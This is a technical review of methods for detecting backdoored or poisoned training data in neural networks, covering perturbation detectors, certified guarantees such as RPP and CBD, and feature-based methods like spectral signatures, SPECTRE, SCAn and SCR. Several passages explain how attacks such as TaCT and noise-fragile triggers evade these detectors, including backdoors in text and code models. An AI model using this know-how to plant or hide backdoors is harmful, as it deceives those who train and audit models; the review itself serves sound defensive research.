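*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each input with many clean images and computes the entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely they spread over the classes. It treats low entropy as suspicious. In the paper's example, 600 of 50,000 handwritten digits carried a small square and the label 7. When the researchers blended a clean 8 with other digits, the predictions varied, but when they added the square to the same 8, the network classified every blend as a 7.

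STRIP assumes that one trigger works on any image and survives the blending. When Guo and colleagues tried a trigger that works only on images from one class, STRIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.62.

SCALE-UP makes five copies of an image, multiplies the pixel values by 3 in the first copy and by 5, 7, 9 and 11 in the others, and caps any value above the maximum. The score is the share of copies to which the model gives the same label as the original image, and a high share is suspicious. The defender needs only the predicted labels, so the test works on a model that someone else hosts.

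The cut-off at the maximum pixel value weakens the method, because any pixel brighter than a third of that maximum turns fully bright at the first step. *IBD-PSC* points out that a white-square trigger can vanish into the white area that forms around it, while a clean picture that is already black and white hardly changes. Guo and colleagues also report failures on simple datasets such as MNIST and traffic signs, where they suspect that the network has overfitted clean images too.

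Guo and colleagues also tested an informed attacker who controls training and penalises the network whenever a brightened triggered image still gets the target class. This lowered SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.47, but mild random noise then removed most of the backdoor's effect. They present such noise as a defence against the attack. It wouldn't help RPP find the poisoned samples, though, because a trigger that fails under mild noise doesn't produce the stable predictions RPP relies on.

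**Amplifying the model's parameters.** IBD-PSC changes the network instead of the image, because parameters have no maximum value. It multiplies the learned parameters that batch-normalisation layers use to rescale the network's internal features. The defender first finds how many layers to change, starting with the last and adding earlier ones until the altered network misclassifies more than 60% of 100 clean samples. The defender then makes five altered networks, each with the parameters multiplied by 1.5 in one more layer than the previous network. An image is suspicious if the five networks' average confidence in the original prediction exceeds 0.9.

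**Switching off neurons.** Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed *PSBD* for training data from the outset. It uses dropout, which disables a random share of the network's neurons. Dropout is normally used to aid training, but here the defender applies it when the trained preliminary model makes predictions. The score is the model's confidence in its original prediction minus its average confidence in the same class over three dropout runs, and a low score is suspicious.

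Li and colleagues first tried a simpler score, the standard deviation of the predictions across dropout runs. It worked for BadNets but not for WaNet, where predictions for poisoned samples sometimes varied as much as those for clean ones. Comparing each run with the undisturbed prediction worked much better, and RPP makes the same kind of comparison.

To set the dropout rate in PSBD, the defender looks for rates at which about 80% of predictions for trusted clean samples change class, and picks the one where the suspect dataset as a whole differs most from those samples. The threshold is the 25th percentile of the trusted samples' scores. The average FPR on CIFAR-10 was 13.6% rather than 25%, probably because the model is more confident about images it trained on, so their confidence can drop further.

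### Where the clean predictions go

In the dropout experiments with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, almost all the clean images whose predictions changed moved to the target class. Li and colleagues suggest that dropout removes the details that identify a clean image, so the network predicts from its strongest association, the backdoor. The pattern was weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where most clean images whose predictions changed moved to some other class. For amplified parameters, *IBD-PSC* similarly proves that, under certain assumptions, large enough features always lead to the target class.

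If a disturbance pushes predictions towards the target class, clean images that belong to that class can look poisoned, because their predictions are unlikely to change. *IBD-PSC* reports false alarms separately for the target class and the other classes under eight attacks on CIFAR-10. SCALE-UP wrongly flagged between 54% and 94% of clean images in the target class, and 19% to 29% in the other classes. IBD-PSC did far better in most cases, but with WaNet it wrongly flagged 69% of the target class and 8% of the rest. RPP may have the same problem, so its false alarms are worth checking class by class.

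### Finding the part of the image that matters

*Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) describes Cognitive Distillation, which instead removes as much of the image as it can. It learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 means keep. The mask minimises the sum of three terms: the change in the model's output, the total amount of image kept, and the roughness of the mask. This leaves the smallest smooth region that preserves the prediction, and a very small mask is suspicious. For a stop sign with a yellow square, the region might be little more than the square, whereas a clean sign would need more of its shape and lettering.

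Two sets of experiments allow a rough comparison of all six detectors on balanced CIFAR-10. The figures are TPR and FPR averaged over ten attacks for Lin and colleagues and over seven for Li and colleagues.

| Detector | What it disturbs | Lin and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPP | Pixels, with noise | 94.9% / 9.1% | – |
| IBD-PSC | Model parameters | 91.3% / 9.9% | – |
| SCALE-UP | Pixel brightness | 79.3% / 21.2% | 89.9% / 24.4% |
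| STRIP | Image, by blending | 57.1% / 16.6% | 68.9% / 10.7% |
| PSBD | Neurons, with dropout | – | 99.4% / 13.6% |
| Cognitive Distillation | Image, by masking | – | 85.5% / 15.7% |

Each team's detector has the highest TPR in that team's own experiments, which is common in this field and a reason for some caution. No experiment tested RPP and PSBD together. In these figures, PSBD detects more of the poisoned samples and RPP produces fewer false positives, but the attacks and thresholds differ. PSBD also used far more trusted data, with a clean set of about 2,500 images compared with RPP's 100.

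## What a detection certificate guarantees

Lin and colleagues call RPP the first certified detector of poisoned samples. A certificate is a mathematical proof that should cover every attack meeting certain conditions, whereas a test covers only the attacks tried. In backdoor research, the proof can concern a prediction, a whole model or a single training sample.

### Predictions that survive poisoning

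The simplest certificate of this kind comes from Deep Partition Aggregation, which takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data. With 50 parts, an attacker who flips nine labels can change at most nine votes. Moving one vote from the winning class to the runner-up shrinks the lead by two, so a class that leads by more than 18 votes still wins no matter which nine labels the attacker flips. Another method, RAB, applies randomized smoothing to training: it trains many models on noisy copies of the dataset and combines their predictions by vote.

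A smoothing certificate guarantees that the output will not change, even if that output is wrong (AIhub, *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, 2020). Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a method classifies correctly and with a guarantee.

Lin and colleagues measured certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. On balanced data, Deep Partition Aggregation had 56.2% with nine flipped labels, and RAB had 41.5% with a trigger of size 0.1, measured on the same distance scale as the certified radius. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest, the figures fell to 14.8% and 15.7%. A trigger of size 0.1 is tiny compared with turning a black 3 × 3 square white, which changes 27 pixel values by 1 each, a distance of about 5.2.

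Newer work certifies other outcomes. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, 2025) bounds the parameters that a poisoned training run could produce, and uses those bounds to derive a worst case for the model's performance and for the backdoor's success rate. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) certifies language models against backdoors planted in pre-training. A defender could use either method without learning which samples were poisoned.

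### Models that a detector must flag

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) were the first to certify detection itself. Their method, CBD, inspects a trained model and decides whether it has a backdoor.

The defender takes one image from each class, adds Gaussian noise many times and records the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to each class. The defender then averages each class's share over the images and keeps the largest average. A clean ten-class model that resists the noise assigns most copies of each image to that image's own class, so the largest average stays close to a tenth. A backdoored model can also assign noisy copies of images from other classes to the target class, because the region where the trigger works extends to nearby clean images. To set the threshold s, the defender trains clean "shadow" models on a small trusted dataset, computes the same largest average for each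 and ranks the results.

CBD is certain to flag a backdoored model if

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

Here Δ is the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of the chosen images. π is the lowest probability, over those images, that a noisy triggered copy is still classified as the target class, so it measures how well the trigger resists noise.

The proof uses the same geometry as the certified radius. The model classifies noisy copies of a triggered image as the target class with probability at least π. The clean image is at most Δ away, so the model classifies noisy copies of it as the target class with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ). If this bound exceeds s for every image, the average probability also exceeds s, and CBD flags the model.

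With σ = 1 and s = 0.5, a trigger with π = 0.95 is certain to expose the model if its size is below 1.64. If π is only 0.80, the limit drops to 0.84. The guarantee is therefore more likely to cover triggers that are small and resist noise well. The defender knows σ and s in advance, so they can work out which combinations of size and noise resistance the guarantee covers without seeing an attack.

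Xiang and colleagues tested this with 50 attacks on each of four image datasets. The triggers were random patterns of size 0.75 or less, and every backdoor worked at least 90% of the time.

| Dataset | Backdoored models flagged | Covered by the guarantee | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
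| Tiny ImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

CBD flagged every model that the guarantee covered, as it should if the theorem is right.

Coverage was worse for more familiar triggers. On CIFAR-10, CBD flagged 75% of the models with a BadNets patch, but the guarantee covered only 25%. For blended triggers, the figures were 60% and 40%. Xiang and colleagues attribute low coverage to large triggers. In the same tests, CBD also falsely flagged 25% of clean models, because the researchers had lowered the threshold by discarding the top fifth of the shadow models' values as outliers. Without that adjustment, the false alarms disappeared, but coverage of the BadNets models fell to 5%.

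### What RPP's proof establishes

RPP's certificate concerns a single training sample, and its condition seems to run the other way. Lin and colleagues state that RPP is guaranteed to detect a poisoned sample if the size of its trigger, ‖δ‖, is at least

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here p is the probability that the model gives the target class for the triggered image without noise. q is an upper bound on the probability that noise alone moves the image without the trigger into the target class. ζ is an upper bound on the sample's score, which measures how much noise changes the model's probabilities. Since ζ is unknown, Lin and colleagues estimate it with the detection threshold.

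A preference for large triggers doesn't automatically contradict CBD. CBD looks at the surroundings of clean images, which the effect of a distant trigger may not reach. RPP looks at the triggered image itself. But the proof has to support the claim, and it goes like this:

1. Without the trigger, noisy copies of the image land in the target class with probability at most q.
2. The trigger moves the cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖. By the flat-boundary argument behind the certified radius, the probability of the target class is now at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖/σ).
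3. Noise therefore lowers the target probability from p to that value or less. The score uses the largest change in any class, so it is at least p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖/σ).
4. Suppose the score is no higher than ζ. Then p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖/σ) is also no higher than ζ, and rearranging this gives ‖δ‖ ≥ R.

RPP flags samples with low scores. If ζ is the threshold, the fourth step of the proof assumes that RPP has flagged the sample and concludes that the trigger is at least as large as R. This is the converse of the theorem. The proof instead establishes that RPP misses every poisoned sample whose trigger is smaller than R.

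For example, suppose σ = 1, p = 0.99, q = 0.10 and the threshold is 0.5, which makes R about 1.26. For a trigger of size 1, the second step limits the target probability under noise to 39%. The score is then at least 0.60, so RPP is certain to miss the sample. For a trigger of size 5, the second step allows a target probability of up to 99.99%. The third step then gives a lower bound slightly below zero. Every score meets that bound, so the sample could fall on either side of the threshold.

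RPP would miss a large trigger, say of size 5, that works perfectly on the exact training image but fails under any noise. This is because noise would lower its target probability from 0.99 to almost zero, giving it a score of about 0.99.

The theorem still fails if ζ is read literally, as a true upper bound on the score. For the fragile trigger, ζ would have to be about 0.99, and a score below 0.99 can still be above a threshold of 0.5.

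Lin and colleagues also assume that noise lowers the probability of the target class. In their CIFAR-10 tests of four attacks, this held for at least 99.6% of triggered test images. But the fragile trigger easily satisfies this assumption, which concerns only the direction of the change, while RPP requires the change to be small.

Fragile triggers also exist in practice. Xiang and colleagues used the image-warping backdoor WaNet to train 20 models on a traffic-sign dataset and 20 on a house-number dataset. They classified each test image by a majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies. Even a little noise made the attack success rate drop quickly, while accuracy on clean images barely fell. They concluded that CBD could neither detect nor certify such attacks. RPP flagged most warped samples on balanced CIFAR-10, but that result can't be due to the theorem.

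The measured detection rates also conflict with a guarantee based on size. In one experiment on balanced MNIST, Lin and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the images with triggers of size 6, and RPP detected 73.1% of them. With σ = 0.1, their usual noise level for MNIST, R could reach 6 only if the two Φ⁻¹ terms were 60 standard deviations apart, which no realistic probabilities would produce. The triggers were therefore far larger than R, yet RPP missed more than a quarter of the poisoned samples. Lin and colleagues describe these results as aligning well with their certification.

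The RPP paper compares its proof with CBD's and notes that the two use opposite halves of the same lemma. CBD flags models with high values, so it needs a lower bound on a backdoored model's value. RPP flags samples with low scores, so it needs an upper bound on a poisoned sample's score, but the half of the lemma it uses gives a lower bound.

Lin and colleagues published RPP in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The journal lists the paper with the note "J2C Certification", a publishing distinction unrelated to the mathematical certificate.

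### A guarantee that would point the right way

If noise only lowers the target probability, no class's probability can change by more than one minus the target probability averaged over the sample's noisy copies. This difference is an upper bound on the score, so RPP must flag any sample whose average target probability is at least one minus the threshold.

This condition depends on how well the trigger resists noise, not on its size, and the required resistance varies widely with the threshold. On the balanced house-number dataset, where Lin and colleagues found a threshold of around 0.5, the target class's probability would need to average at least 50% under noise. On the most uneven version of the same dataset, the threshold was about 0.001, so the average would need to be 99.9%, which few triggers are likely to sustain.

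This bound nearly restates what the detector measures, so it adds little new information. To guarantee anything about future attacks, the defender would have to assume a minimum level of noise resistance, as CBD does with π. An attacker who knows the method can try to stay below that level, as the attack with noisy cover samples does.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that certified detection and certified training could eventually be combined to cover the whole range of attacks. Detection would catch strong backdoors, and robust training would stop the model from learning weak ones. The published certificates still leave a wide gap between the weak backdoors and the strong ones. RAB certified fewer than half of the test images against a trigger of size 0.1, and CBD often can't certify that it will detect an ordinary patch.

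### Trying to certify a real sample

Even with a correct theorem, a defender couldn't run RPP's certification procedure on a suspect dataset. Lin and colleagues list the trigger δ among its inputs, because the procedure has to compute p from the triggered image and compare ‖δ‖ with R. A defender who already had the trigger could search the dataset for it. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves could still use the procedure to find out how much of it the guarantee covers.

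A separate problem is that three noisy copies, though enough for the score, give very little information about q. To estimate q, the procedure classifies J noisy copies of the image, counts the most common class and computes an upper confidence limit for that class's probability. If J is 3 and all three copies get the same class, the upper limit is 1. Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, so R becomes minus infinity, which would seem to certify everything.

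Lin and colleagues also require the trigger to be no larger than σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). For any p below 1, that maximum becomes minus infinity as well, so no trigger can satisfy it. If two of the three copies agree, the 95% upper limit is 0.983. With σ = 1 and p = 0.99, the procedure could then certify only triggers of size 0.21 or less. All the triggers in the certification experiments were at least 0.8 in size.

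The extra size limit is doubtful. Lin and colleagues present it as a corollary that every trigger meets when the theorem's conditions hold. In the earlier example, with p = 0.99 and q = 0.10, the limit would be about 3.6, but an attacker could still use the fragile trigger of size 5.

In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues report "certification coverage" of 90.4% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and 84.5% to 96.7% on ImageNet10, a ten-class set of photographs. These figures appear to be ordinary true positive rates for triggers of size 0.8 or more, a cutoff that is the same for every sample, whereas R depends on the sample's own probabilities. The RPP figures are useful as measurements, but they don't show how many samples a proof covers. Xiang and colleagues, by contrast, report the share of attacks that CBD caught separately from the share that their theorem covered.

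### The limit on false alarms

The other half of RPP's certificate limits false positives on clean samples. Lin and colleagues state that, with n trusted samples, the false positive rate is at most α + 1/(n + 1), or 6.0% for α = 0.05 and n = 100.

This limit follows only from ranking clean scores against each other, so meeting it doesn't show that the detector works. A detector that scored samples at random would also meet the limit, and would flag about 6% of both the poisoned and the clean samples.

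The 6.0% limit applies to the average over many possible sets of trusted samples. Lin and colleagues state it for any given set, but that stronger claim is false. A defender normally has one set of 100. If it contains unusually few low-scoring images, the sixth-smallest score will be too high and the detector will flag too many clean samples.

When scores have no ties, the false positive rate for one trusted set follows a Beta(6, 95) distribution, with a mean of 5.9% and a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. About 44% of trusted sets would give a rate above 6.0%, and 5% would give one above roughly 10%.

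Xiang and colleagues state CBD's limit in this more careful form. With 100 shadow models and no outliers removed, they get the same Beta(6, 95) distribution. The shadow models' values must also be at least as high, on the whole, as those of real clean models, which they checked on all four datasets. Discarding outliers loosens the limit. If the defender discards 20 of the 100 values, the distribution becomes Beta(25, 76), with a mean of about 25%. In their test, the false positive rate for clean CIFAR-10 models at that setting was 25%.

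An RPP user who wants more assurance can choose a stricter threshold. Taking the third-smallest trusted score instead of the sixth gives a roughly 94% chance that the false positive rate is below 6%, but the detector will probably miss more poisoned samples.

Lin and colleagues tested their limit on CIFAR-10. They set aside 1,000 clean images, drew n of them at random to set the threshold and measured the false positive rate on the rest. They repeated this 300 times. For n = 100 and α = 0.05, the 95th percentile of the false positive rates was between 4.0% and 5.5%, depending on how uneven the training data were.

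These values are too low to be 95th percentiles. If the threshold was the sixth-smallest score, random splits should give an average of 5.9% and a 95th percentile of about 10% for any model. The reported values look more like averages, perhaps from a slightly stricter threshold than the one in the formula. Either way, they don't support the claim that the limit holds for each trusted set.

### Why the measured rates are higher

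The false positive rate was often far above 6% in the main experiments, where Lin and colleagues used a balanced trusted set of 100 images even when the training data were very imbalanced. In a separate experiment, they gave the trusted set the same mix of classes as the training data. Both columns below show the range of false positive rates against BadNets, from balanced to very imbalanced data.

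| Dataset | Balanced trusted set | Trusted set with matching class mix |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.2–23.9% | 2.9–11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9–29.6% | 3.0–12.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.0–31.2% | 1.7–4.7% |
| ImageNet10 | 11.6–24.6% | 7.3–13.7% |

A rate of 31.2% is almost 11 standard deviations above the mean of Beta(6, 95), so an unlucky trusted set can't explain it. The experiment must have violated an assumption of the proof.

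That assumption is exchangeability, which means that nobody could tell from the scores alone whether a clean sample came from the trusted set or from the dataset under inspection. A trusted set with equal class sizes breaks this assumption when the class sizes in the training data are uneven. Suppose one class is 200 times as large as each of nine others, so that it makes up about 96% of the dataset but only a tenth of the trusted set. If noise tends to push predictions towards the largest class, clean images of that class will have low scores, and a threshold based mostly on the other classes will flag many of them.

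Matching the class mix lowered the highest rate on every dataset, which suggests that the class mismatch caused much of the excess. It can't be the whole explanation, because the mixes already agree on balanced CIFAR-10, and the false positive rate there still ranged from 3.2% for SIG, which uses sinusoidal stripes, to 19.6% for Narcissus. Both are clean-label attacks. If the trusted and inspected samples were exchangeable, the average rate would be about 5.9% under every attack.

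The most obvious remaining difference is that the preliminary model was trained on the inspected images but has never seen the trusted samples. Memorisation could add false alarms by making predictions for the inspected images steadier under noise. It could also prevent some false alarms, because confidence that starts higher can drop more under noise.

One of Lin and colleagues' experiments hints that memorisation is not the main cause of false alarms. They ran RPP on balanced CIFAR-10 with preliminary models trained for 20, 50 and 100 epochs (passes through the data), and the false positive rate fell from 9.8% to 6.3% and then to 4.5%. If memorisation were the main cause, the rate should have risen with longer training. On the most uneven data, it rose only slightly, from 14.4% to 15.4%. These runs used only the BadNets trigger, so they don't explain the 19.6% for Narcissus.

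The test with 1,000 reserved images can't settle the matter. The images used to set the threshold and those used to test it were all kept out of training, so the test checks the ranking argument only where exchangeability holds almost by construction.

Including the trusted samples in the preliminary training would restore exchangeability if they come from the same distribution as the clean part of the dataset. The average limit of 5.9% would then apply again for untied scores. The trusted samples would also need the same kinds of label errors and duplicates as the rest, since carefully checked images may be easier or harder for the model than ordinary ones. This is hard to arrange for web-scraped data, because the defender's trusted images probably come from a different source.

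## Finding poisoned samples in a model's internal features

The detectors described so far disturb a sample or the model and measure how the output changes. Other detectors leave both unchanged and examine the model's internal features, the long list of numbers that one of its later layers produces for each image before the model assigns a class.

In the target class, clean and poisoned samples share a label, but the network reaches it in different ways. It classifies a clean speed-limit sign by its shape and digits, and a poisoned stop sign by the yellow square, usually together with some of the stop sign's own characteristics. The features of an attacked class should therefore form two groups, while those of any other class form one.

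Clean and poisoned samples are much harder to separate by their pixels than by the network's internal features. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, using handwritten digits with a tenth of each class poisoned. (This is a different Chen from the one who published the sunglasses attack.) Clustering the raw images gave an accuracy of 58.6%, while clustering the internal features gave 99.97%.

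### The two methods of 2018

Tran and colleagues called the trace that poison leaves in the features a spectral signature. They process one class at a time.

1. Record each sample's features h and subtract the class average h̄.
2. Find the direction v in which the centred features vary most. In linear algebra, this is the top singular vector.
3. Score each sample as ((h − h̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
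4. Remove the samples with the highest scores and retrain.

This works if the poison creates the direction of greatest variation. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the centres of the clean and poisoned groups are Δ apart, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the centres. In one experiment, poisoned aeroplane images raised the bird class's largest singular value, which measures spread in the direction of greatest variation, by 35%. The second-largest rose by only 8%.

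Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method must work. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, it is enough that

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Some threshold then leaves less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. The centres must be at least 7.7σ apart for a class that is 10% poisoned and 24.5σ apart for one that is 1% poisoned, so the guarantee is weakest for small amounts of poison.

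The experiments follow the same pattern. In the eight attacks that Tran and colleagues tabulate, at most 7 of 500 poisoned images survived the removal step, but when there were only 250 poisoned images, up to 57 survived. Merging cats and dogs into one "pets" class made the clean images more varied, yet no more than six poisoned images survived in any of those tests.

Chen and colleagues published the other founding method, activation clustering, in the same year. They take each sample's features from the last hidden layer, group the samples by class and compress each sample's features to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then splits every class into two clusters, placing each sample in the cluster with the nearer centre.

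k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender has to judge whether the split means anything. Chen and colleagues propose three tests.

- **Size.** Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, with 70/30 as the worst case. Classes with 15% poison split 85/15.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how much closer samples lie to their own cluster than to the other one. It was 0.11 or less for clean classes and usually higher for poisoned ones, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.
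- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and lets it classify the removed samples. Clean samples mostly get their own label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the class they came from.

Reclassification separated clean from poisoned clusters in every case, but it requires another training run. Comparing cluster sizes takes the least computation but is the most error-prone test. A class of warning signs with 30% poisoned samples split 71/29, almost exactly like the clean class of handwritten fours.

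Clustering also worked on text. Chen and colleagues added the made-up signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. Clustering found all of the poisoned reviews with no false alarms, and the signature was among the most prominent words in the smaller cluster, so a person could have worked out the trigger. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough to create a backdoor that always worked.

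Researchers still use both methods as standard baselines, and a recent test shows an odd weakness in the spectral one. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, put a white square on CIFAR-10 images. As the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 5% and 10%, the AUROC of the spectral score fell from 0.93 to 0.81 and 0.55, although the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time at every rate. (Activation clustering caught at least 91% of the poison at the two lower rates and flagged nothing at 10%, because of a rule about cluster size.)

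Part of the fall comes from how Tamang scored the method. He ranked samples within their own class, so the top-ranked images of a clean class rank as high as the poisoned ones. Even a perfect ranking of the target class could have scored at most about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78.

The remaining gap at 10% arises because the attacker moved 5,000 images into a target class that already had 5,000 of its own. Since the two groups are the same size, the class average lies halfway between them, and squared distance from that average doesn't separate them.

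### When natural variation hides the poison

Natural variation can also make the spectral method fail, because the direction in which a class varies most may be unrelated to the trigger. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the poison makes up 5% of the class and is shifted by 6 in the second direction. The shift adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 36, or about 1.7, to the second direction's variance of 1, for a total of 2.7. The variance in the first direction is 100, so the method uses that direction and misses the shift.

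Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found this in most of the attacks they tested. One attack used 125 truck images labelled as deer to plant a single-pixel backdoor. The backdoor worked 63% of the time before the spectral method cleaned the data and 83% of the time afterwards, because the method had deleted clean deer images and left the poison in place.

SPECTRE whitens the features, which means rescaling them so that clean data vary equally in every direction. In the example above, the variances become 1 and 2.7, and the poisoned direction stands out. The defender has to estimate the clean variation from data that include the poison, so SPECTRE uses robust estimators, which limit how much a small group of outliers can affect the result.

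These estimators need far more samples than a class provides. The features in the CIFAR-10 experiments had 4,096 dimensions, and each class had only 5,000 clean images. So SPECTRE first reduces the features to a few dozen dimensions, choosing the number automatically. Its final score weights the directions so that stronger ones count more but weaker ones still contribute. This is a compromise between a sample's total distance from the centre, which uses every direction equally, and the spectral score, which uses only the strongest one.

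In the truck attack, SPECTRE found 124 of the 125 poisoned images, and the backdoor no longer worked after retraining. Whitening with a robust estimate was essential in some cases. For one striped trigger with 125 poisoned images, it found 124, while whitening with an ordinary estimate found none.

SPECTRE needs no trusted samples. To find the target class, it runs on every class and picks the one with the highest average score. It picked the correct class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. But the defender has to supply the fraction of the class that is poisoned, which is unknown in practice.

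### When clean and poisoned features mix

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced TaCT, an attack that evades activation clustering. Chen and colleagues, writing within the previous year, had seen no obvious way for a data contributor to do this. TaCT's trigger works only on images from a chosen source class, and the attacker adds cover samples from other classes. The network then has to combine the trigger with the natural content of the image, so the poisoned features are no longer distinct from clean ones.

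The attack needs few cover samples. On traffic signs, with 2% of the data poisoned and 0.1% used as cover, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the source class and 12% of images from other classes. To catch 95% of attacked classes, a defender using activation clustering would also have to flag 77.5% of clean classes, compared with 0% for ordinary attacks.

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to find such mixtures using information from all classes. They treat each sample's features as the sum of an identity, which is the same for the whole class, and a variation, such as lighting or pose. They assume the variation follows the same pattern in every class, so a defender can learn it from a small clean dataset and apply it to all of them.

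SCAn then fits each class once with a single identity and once with two. Two identities always fit at least slightly better than one, so SCAn compares the improvement across classes and flags those where it is unusually large. On TaCT attacks against traffic signs, it caught 95% of the attacked classes while wrongly flagging only 0.15% of the clean ones.

SCAn looks for two groups with different centres, but a sample-specific trigger may barely move the centre. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, also criticise SCAn's assumption that features follow a normal distribution. In their test of an attack with varying triggers, about 60% of the features were not normally distributed.

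Their detector, Beatrix, examines how features occur together. Suppose half of a class's clean images have the values (2, 0) for two features, the other half have (0, 2), and every poisoned image has (1, 1). The clean and poisoned images both average (1, 1), but the product of the two features is 0 for each clean image and 1 for each poisoned one. Beatrix collects these products for all pairs of features in a table called a Gram matrix, along with versions that use higher powers. It learns the normal range for each class from clean samples and flags images that fall too far outside it.

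Ma and colleagues built Beatrix to screen incoming inputs. They report an F1 score of 91.1% against sample-specific triggers, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. Other researchers have since used Beatrix on training data.

### A separate baseline for every sample

All of these methods describe what is normal for a class as a whole. Yang and colleagues' detector, SCR (Semantic Counterfactual Residualization), instead estimates what each sample's features would look like without poison and examines only how the actual features differ from that estimate.

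The defender trains a preliminary model and records the features of every training sample and of some trusted clean references, 30 per class by default. SCR then rebuilds the features h of each sample from the references g₁, g₂, … that have the same label. It chooses the weights α that minimise

‖h − Σⱼ αⱼgⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ αⱼ²

subject to every αⱼ being at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1. The rebuilt version is therefore a weighted average of real clean samples. The term with λ discourages SCR from putting all the weight on one reference.

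Subtracting the rebuilt features leaves the residual:

r = h − Σⱼ αⱼgⱼ

A large residual isn't proof of poison, because a clean image may simply look unlike any of the references. Poisoned samples should differ from their rebuilt versions in the same way, however, since they share a trigger mechanism. SCR looks for this common shift by fitting a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to the residuals of each class:

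p(r) = (1 − π) N(r; 0, I) + π N(r; u, I)

The clean group is centred on zero. The other group is centred on an unknown shift u and makes up a share π of the class. The I means that both groups have the same spread in every direction. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each residual is to belong to the shifted group and recalculating u and π from those probabilities.

The mixture finds some shift in every class, so SCR checks which classes have an unusually strong one. If the features have d dimensions, the strength in class c is U_c = ‖u_c‖/√d. SCR converts this into an outlier score:

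Z_c = (U_c − median of U) / MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a class's strength and the median strength. A small minimum value prevents division by zero. Unlike the standard deviation, the MAD hardly changes if one class has an enormous shift. SCR then inspects individual samples only in classes with Z above 10.

In those classes, each sample's score is the length of its residual along the shared direction:

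s = r · u/‖u‖

SCR flags a sample if s exceeds a threshold calculated from the clean references. The mixture model justifies using s as the score, because the log-likelihood ratio between the shifted and clean groups is ‖u‖s − ‖u‖²/2, which depends on the sample only through s.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Real features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the steps. Suppose a class has two clean references, at (0, 0) and (10, 0). The horizontal direction might reflect how much sky is in the picture, which varies naturally. The trigger moves features upwards by 4. With λ set to zero, SCR gives:

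| Sample | Features | Rebuilt | Residual | Size of residual | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean | (7, 0.5) | (7, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unusual clean | (15, 0) | (10, 0) | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Poisoned | (3, 4) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned | (8, 4) | (8, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 |

For the ordinary clean sample, SCR puts a weight of 0.3 on the left reference and 0.7 on the right. It can't rebuild the unusual sample, because no weighted average of the references lies beyond (10, 0).

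If the class contains many such poisoned samples, the mixture will find a shift u close to (0, 4), with a strength of 4/√2, or about 2.83. If the median strength across ten classes is 0.5 and the MAD is 0.1, the class has a Z of about 23 and SCR inspects its samples. The poisoned ones have the highest scores, whereas ranking by residual size would have put the unusual clean sample first.

### What each part of SCR contributes

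Yang and colleagues removed or replaced one part of SCR at a time. Each cell shows the TPR and FPR, averaged over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.71% / 1.96% | 99.87% / 0.43% | 99.81% / 0.23% |
| Subtract the average of all references | 90.51% / 0.58% | 77.48% / 0.01% | 44.44% / 0.04% |
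| Subtract the average of the five nearest | 80.08% / 0.37% | 88.36% / 0.01% | 65.56% / 0.04% |
| Subtract the nearest reference | 18.13% / 0.16% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| No class screening | 99.81% / 47.07% | 99.87% / 56.22% | 99.81% / 63.03% |
| Score by size of residual | 70.23% / 0.72% | 15.97% / 0.02% | 25.48% / 0.03% |

The individual baseline matters most on the datasets with many classes. Some of these averages probably come from all-or-nothing results. On Tiny ImageNet, SCR's 44.44% is four ninths to two decimal places, the score it would get by finding all the poison in four attacks and none in the other five. That could easily happen, because SCR flags nothing in a class that doesn't pass the screening threshold.

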